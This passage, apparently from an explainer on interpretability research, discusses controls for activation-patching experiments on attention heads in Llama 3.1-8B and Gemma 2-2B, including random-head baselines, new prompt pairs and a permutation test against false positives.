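| Copy from a donor with the same rule but other tokens | The patch carries the answer token itself | The patch may carry the answer's position |
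| Patch random positions | A disturbance anywhere has the same effect | Nearby positions may carry the same information |
| Test on new prompt pairs | The heads scored well by chance on the first pairs | The result may depend on a shared template |
| Predict the new answer in advance | The patch only disrupts the model | The patch may copy the predicted answer |

Patching random heads gives a better baseline than the unpatched model, because even random heads can raise accuracy. When Wessel copied random heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one, ABA accuracy rose from 59.5% to 66.5% in Llama 3.1-8B, although it fell in Gemma 2-2B. Both Wessel and Chen and colleagues chose their random heads from outside the circuit, so this control can't show whether the selected heads are better than other important ones.

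New pairs are most informative when they also change the surface details. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, and found that training on only a few names could lead to overfitting.

Testing many heads can also produce false positives. Gemma 2-2B has 208 heads, so about ten would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none had any effect. Wessel randomly reversed the signs of the scores 5,000 times, recorded the highest average among all the heads each time, and accepted only heads whose original average exceeded 95% of those maximums.

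A patching result is especially convincing when different patches to the same prompt lead to different predicted answers. In Wessel's prompts without examples, Gemma tended to answer P or Q depending on the rule in the donor run, so the difference had to come from the patches.

Nguyen and colleagues checked their result with random heads, layer-matched heads and new prompt pairs. It would also be useful to patch from a donor puzzle that calls for Rule 3 but shares no letters with the original. If the donor's decision heads still raised the score of 3, they would have to carry the rule's number or place in the list instead of the letters that identify it.
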